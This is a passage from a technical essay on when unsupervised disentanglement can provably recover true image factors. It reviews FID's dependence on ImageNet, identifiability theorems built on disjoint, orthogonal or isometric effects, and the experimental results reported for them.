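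*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, by Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), shows how ImageNet's categories can affect a score that seems to need no labels. They generated faces with StyleGAN2 and selected a set in which the Inception network's top classifications occurred as often as in real photographs. FID improved by about 11%, from 5.30 to 4.70, although no image had changed. When they measured the same selection with features from CLIP, which hadn't been trained on ImageNet, the improvement was only 0.7%. ImageNet has no category for faces, and FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, where the network detected things like seat belts and bow ties.

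FID uses a different network from TPL and compares whole sets of images, so TPL doesn't necessarily have the same fault. But the risk is similar, and the low TPL for colour saturation may be an example.

However, a useful perceptual distance does not require labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) compared distances with people's judgements of which images look alike. Network features matched those judgements much better than older measures did, even when the networks had learned without labels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes a distance called PIM that uses no human annotations and performs about as well as LPIPS, a popular distance trained on such judgements. Computing TPL with PIM would remove the labels from the calculation and show whether the minima in the rotation test depend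 on VGG16.

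## When do local effects guarantee that the true factors are found?

Zietlow and colleagues were able to ruin a VAE's disentanglement without changing any object or factor value in the images, so success on one dataset is little evidence of success on another. Some researchers have therefore looked for conditions that guarantee success. They call a model identifiable if, under stated assumptions, every version of it that fits the data recovers the true factors, apart from their order and scale. Several recent guarantees depend on how each factor affects the image, so they are the closest thing to a theory of spatial locality.

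### Four pixels

A simpler version of the coloured room has four grey pixels. The latent a sets the brightness of pixels 1 and 2 (the wall), and b sets the brightness of pixels 3 and 4 (the floor). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives u and v, as before. The table shows how much each pixel changes when one latent rises by 1, so its rows are the columns of the Jacobian.

| Latent | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
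|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| v | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Each pixel depends on at most one of a and b, but on both u and v. A rule that each pixel may depend on only one latent therefore excludes the rotation.

A weaker rule is that the effects must be orthogonal, meaning that the products of the two effects at each pixel must sum to 0. For a and b, every product is 0. For u and v, the sum is −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5, which is also 0, so orthogonality alone doesn't distinguish the two codes.

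It can if the strength of the effects varies between images. Suppose that in a second image the wall responds to a twice as strongly. The effects of u are then (1.41, 1.41, 0.71, 0.71) and those of v are (−1.41, −1.41, 0.71, 0.71), and their products sum to −3. Rescaling a before the rotation would make the sum zero in the second image but nonzero in the first.

### Recovering correlated concepts

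Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) derive guarantees from both rules in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* They call the first rule "disjoint mechanisms" and the second "independent mechanisms", a term from earlier work by Luigi Gresele and co-authors. The factors themselves may be statistically dependent, because "independent" here describes their effects.

They start with a trained network, such as a classifier, that turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers. They then look for directions in the embedding that each follow one true factor. In their opening example, a classifier misclassifies a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern because most of its pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. An explanation of the error has to separate darkness from lanterns even though they usually occur together. Independent component analysis (ICA)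 is unsuitable because it assumes that the factors are independent.

The guarantee assumes that the network's embedding is an invertible linear mixture of the true factors and is unaffected by any change to the image that the factors could not have caused. If the factors also have disjoint effects, any full set of directions that respond to disjoint sets of pixels in a single image matches the factors, whatever the factors' distribution.

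When the effects are orthogonal, finding the true factors requires two images between which the relative strengths of all the factors change, as in the four-pixel example. Leemann and colleagues illustrate what happens when this condition isn't met with a sky divided into "left sky" and "right sky". If both parts always respond equally strongly, "upper sky" and "lower sky" could serve just as well as factors.

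To find disjoint directions in practice, the method maps how strongly each direction responds to every pixel, takes absolute values, scales each map to length 1 and penalises the overlap between maps. For u and v, the overlap is 1, the maximum. Without the absolute values, it would be 0, and the method would test only for orthogonality. The L₁ penalty of Rhodes and Lee depends on absolute values for the same reason.

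Unlike spatial locality, this condition doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so one factor could affect the black squares of a chessboard pattern and another the white squares. The set of pixels each factor affects can also change from image to image, which allows for moving objects. But two factors can't affect the same pixel in the same image, whereas the rectangular masks of Zhu and colleagues can overlap freely. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover their model, however small its masks are.

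### Tests on shapes and birds

Leemann and colleagues first built two datasets to match the theory. They used exact encoders and mixed their outputs with a random matrix. In FourBars, three bars change shade and one moves up and down. The effects are disjoint but always equally strong, and only the search for disjoint effects recovered the factors. ColorBar shows a single bar that varies in colour, width and vertical position. Its effects overlap, but they are orthogonal and vary in strength, and only the search for orthogonal effects succeeded. In each case, the successful method had a perfect DCI score.

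They then trained four kinds of VAE on versions of 3D Shapes in which two factors were correlated. The table gives average DCI scores over five seeds when those factors were floor colour and wall colour.

| VAE | Original dimensions | PCA | ICA | Orthogonal effects | Disjoint effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| FactorVAE | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
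| β-TCVAE | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |

Across three pairs of correlated factors, the disjoint search scored best in 11 of 12 cases, though some of its leads were smaller than the standard errors. In the other case, where orientation and size were correlated, it lowered FactorVAE's score from 0.712 to 0.556. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to any of these cases, because the object's colour, shape and size share pixels and the VAEs don't encode every factor linearly. Floor and wall colour occupy separate pixels, which may be why the search helped with this pair in all four models.

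ICA can be much better when the factors are independent. On a classifier trained with uncorrelated 3D Shapes factors, it scored 0.652, against 0.369 for the disjoint search. With strong correlations, the disjoint search scored slightly higher (0.435 against 0.409). The new methods brought little or no improvement on photographs of a robotic arm, and they made β-TCVAE worse. Leemann and colleagues attribute this to the VAEs, whose blurry reconstructions suggest that the embeddings had lost information about the arm.

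Their most realistic test uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained a classifier with a 512-number embedding, searched it for 30 directions and matched each one to the most similar of 312 attributes that describe the species, such as wing colour and beak shape. The disjoint search reached an average rank correlation of 0.559. ConceptSHAP, an earlier method for finding concepts, reached 0.545, while PCA reached 0.440 and ICA 0.390. The lead over ConceptSHAP is slight, and choosing the best of 312 attributes inflates all these numbers. The true factors behind the photographs are unknown, so the experiment can't check the guarantee.

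The first direction the search found ran from white birds to black birds. People recognise this concept immediately, but it covers the whole bird, as would many other concepts that describe the same bird.

### What if the effects overlap?

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) proves guarantees for nonlinear generators without assuming a linear embedding, and it allows a factor to consist of several numbers. The learned factors match the true ones if effects are disjoint within each set and no true factor can be split into parts with disjoint effects. Without the last condition, a model could split a factor that controls both eyes and group the left eye with the mouth. A factor with only one number always meets this condition because it can't be split.

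For a dot that moves around the image, the guarantee covers its two position coordinates only as a pair. Horizontal and vertical movement change many of the same pixels at the dot's edge, so disjointness can't separate the two coordinates.

Matthes and colleagues also address a problem that Rhodes and Lee ran into, where a dimension moved one dot in some images and a different dot in others. This switch can't happen if the learned factors match the true ones around every code, the generator is smooth, different nearby codes give different images, and the possible codes form a single connected region, even with one factor held fixed.

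Two of their other conditions permit some overlap. Under the first, factors may share pixels if neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's. The learned generator's Jacobian must then have no more nonzero entries than the true one's, and a technical condition must rule out unusual cancellations. The second condition is that the true axes give the Jacobian with the fewest nonzero entries. For example, suppose two factors each change ten pixels and share four, so the true axes give 20 nonzero entries. A mixture of the factors can affect 16 pixels, and its effects can cancel on at most the four shared ones, which leaves 12. Replacing one factor with this mixture therefore gives at least 22 entries, more than the true axes give. If the factors shared six pixels, the mixture could affect as few as eight, and the total could fall to 18.

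Partial occlusion can satisfy these weaker conditions. When a cube hides part of a ball, both objects affect the pixels along their common border, but each also affects pixels that the other does not. If the cube hides the ball completely, changing the ball's colour has no effect on the image, and none of these guarantees applies.

Lighting is worse, because a lamp that affects every pixel also affects all the pixels that any other factor changes. It also breaks the rule about nonzero entries. If a smile changes ten pixels, subtracting just enough "smile" from "lamp" cancels the effect at one of them, and the mixture then changes one pixel fewer than the lamp alone. Lipstick and smiling have the same problem if smiling moves the lips as well as the cheeks, because smiling then changes every pixel that lipstick changes.

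When the effects of the true factors overlap, a model restricted to disjoint effects can return the wrong factors. Suppose that in the four-pixel room the true factors are a lamp, which brightens all four pixels, and the shade of the wall paint, which changes only pixels 1 and 2. A model with disjoint effects can describe every image with one number for the wall's brightness and one for the floor's. The floor number depends only on the lamp, but the wall number depends on both the lamp and the paint. Requiring orthogonal effects instead doesn't help here, because the pixel-by-pixel products of the true effects add up to 2, not 0.

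Other guarantees limit how factors interact rather than which pixels they share. In an additive generator, which sums one picture per factor, the effect of one factor never depends on another. The Hessian Penalty encourages the same property. The four-pixel room is additive in a and b but also in u and v, so a guarantee based on additivity also needs some nonlinearity. A related principle, interaction asymmetry, allows factors to interact as long as the parts of a single concept interact in more complicated ways. Matthes and colleagues show that their framework includes both ideas. Occlusion violates strict additivity because the object in front replaces what is behind it.

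### Orthogonal effects in nonlinear generators

Simon and colleagues return to the weaker rule of orthogonal effects and ask what else is needed to find the true factors when the generator is nonlinear. They treat orthogonality as part of what makes something a concept, rather than as a property to check in a dataset. This makes concepts orthogonal by definition, but people may still have concepts whose effects are not orthogonal, such as the lamp and the wall paint.

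Simon and colleagues also add a more technical requirement, which concerns pairs of models that generate the same images. The directions in which one model's latents change an image are a rotation of the other model's directions, and this rotation may differ from code to code. If the rotation stays the same when the latents vary one at a time, it must also stay the same when several vary together. They argue that a violation would be an effect that belongs to a group of factors but to none of its members. This requirement is harder to judge than orthogonality because it applies to every pair of models under consideration.

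The proof stretches or squeezes each factor to run from 0 to 1, so the codes fill a cube. The map from one model's codes to the other's must send edges of the cube to edges, which forces the two sets of axes to agree at a corner. The proof then uses the extra requirement to extend this agreement to the interior.

There are two results:

- If the factors are statistically independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the model is identifiable. The generator must also remain well behaved as factors approach their extremes.
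- If the factors are dependent, the model is still identifiable when each factor has a limited range and every combination of values can occur, even if some combinations are rare.

If a and b are uniform between 0 and 1, both results rule out the rotation in the four-pixel room. The codes (u, v) then fill a diamond, and when u is at its highest, v must be 0. If a and b are Gaussian, the codes form a round cloud and the rotation remains possible, which is why the first result allows only one Gaussian factor.

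In the second result, the factors depend on the range of the data. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball's position on a rectangular field. Distance and angle from a fixed point have orthogonal effects, just as the x and y coordinates do, but only x and y can take every combination of values. On a fan-shaped field, the same rule would select distance and angle.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which allows any generator. Their scrambled codes keep the factors independent but don't keep the effects orthogonal. For example, the earlier room with wall 0.9 and floor 0.5 has the scrambled code (0.82, 0.18). A small increase in the first number changes the wall by 0.47 times that increase and the floor by 1.07 times. For the second number, the multipliers are −0.47 and 1.07. Multiplying the two numbers' effects at each of the four pixels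 and adding the products gives about 1.8 instead of 0, so this code violates the orthogonality rule.

### Testing the orthogonality result

For their main experiments, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that turn simple random numbers into data. The data were short lists of numbers rather than images, produced by generators with three, six or nine known factors whose effects were orthogonal by design. Half of the models had an extra penalty that encouraged orthogonal effects. The table shows results for six independent factors. "Correlation" is the average rank correlation between true and learned factors.

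| Model | Correlation | MIG | DCI disentanglement | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 72% |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 85% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 90% |
| Flow with orthogonality penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 98% |

The penalty helped about as much when the factors were dependent. With nine factors the results were worse, because training sometimes folded the latent space over itself. To prevent this, Simon and colleagues added a loss for codes near the boundary. This loss requires some knowledge of the factors' range.

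A second experiment, on images, removed orthogonality instead of adding it. An ordinary β-VAE adds separate noise to each latent dimension, which tends to make the effects orthogonal. Simon and colleagues replaced this with noise that can be correlated across dimensions and kept the rest of the model and its training the same. Over ten seeds, DCI fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. The β-VAE's scores on 3D Shapes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.30, but the drop was more than three standard errors. This supports the explanation that VAEs succeed because of the form of the noise as well as independence.

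The penalty has not been applied to images. It requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which Simon and colleagues say takes a prohibitive amount of computation for high-dimensional data. So the experiments show that the theorem works when its assumptions hold, but they don't test whether photographs satisfy those assumptions.

### Steps of equal size

Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, use a stronger condition called local isometry. The effects of the latents must be orthogonal and also have length 1 everywhere, so a small step in any direction changes the image by the same amount. The true factors need to satisfy this only after a suitable rescaling of each factor and a linear mixing. If they are also independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian, two existing algorithms recover them:

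1. Hessian eigenmaps (HLLE) finds the nearest neighbours of each image, estimates the main directions of variation among them and fits these local descriptions together. This recovers the factors up to a linear mixture.
2. ICA undoes the mixture.

Local isometry can hold even when the factors' effects aren't disjoint. For example, when a white square moves over a black background, horizontal and vertical movement change some of the same pixels but still satisfy local isometry. HLLE recovers the square's position in tilted coordinates, and ICA can undo the tilt because the positions are uniformly distributed.

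Horan and colleagues also tested realistic images. They selected two recognisable directions in the latent space of StyleGAN2, such as a cat's pose and fur colour, and generated 3,000 images that varied only in these. Their method recovered the two factors in all eight such datasets. For one set of cat images, the correlation with the true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for a standard autoencoder. Local isometry held only roughly for that set, where distances between neighbouring images had a correlation of 0.68 with distances in the recovered code. The method therefore seems to work even when the assumption is only approximately true.

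The number of images is a bigger obstacle. The proof assumes infinitely many. With two factors, 3,000 images give about 55 values per factor, but the same density with six factors would require 27 billion images. Neighbouring images must also be close enough for the distance between them to be informative, and the positions in XYSquares are too widely spaced for that.

### Is there a guarantee for perceptual simplicity?

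None of these theorems involves how easily someone recognises a change. The perceptual simplicity loss of Zhu and colleagues can't by itself guarantee that the true factors are found, because with an unrestricted recogniser it can reach zero for u and v as well as for a and b.

Pairs of images can guarantee that a model finds the true factors if the pairs come from the world and not from the model. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves this for pairs of real images that share some factors but not others. Pairs with the same wall and floor colours let a model separate those two factors from the rest, but not from each other. Pairs that share only the wall colour of those two then isolate wall colour. The model doesn't need names for the factors, but it needs pairs in which some of the true factors stay the same. A generator that makes its own pairs might hold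 u fixed instead.

Without such pairs, a guarantee would probably require limiting the recogniser. If it could use only one pixel for each latent, it could recover a from pixel 1 and b from pixel 3, but not u or v, which each require a wall pixel and a floor pixel. The right code would then have the lower loss. However, this limit makes simplicity a kind of locality, and it would not help with a smile and lipstick if recognising either required using the whole mouth.
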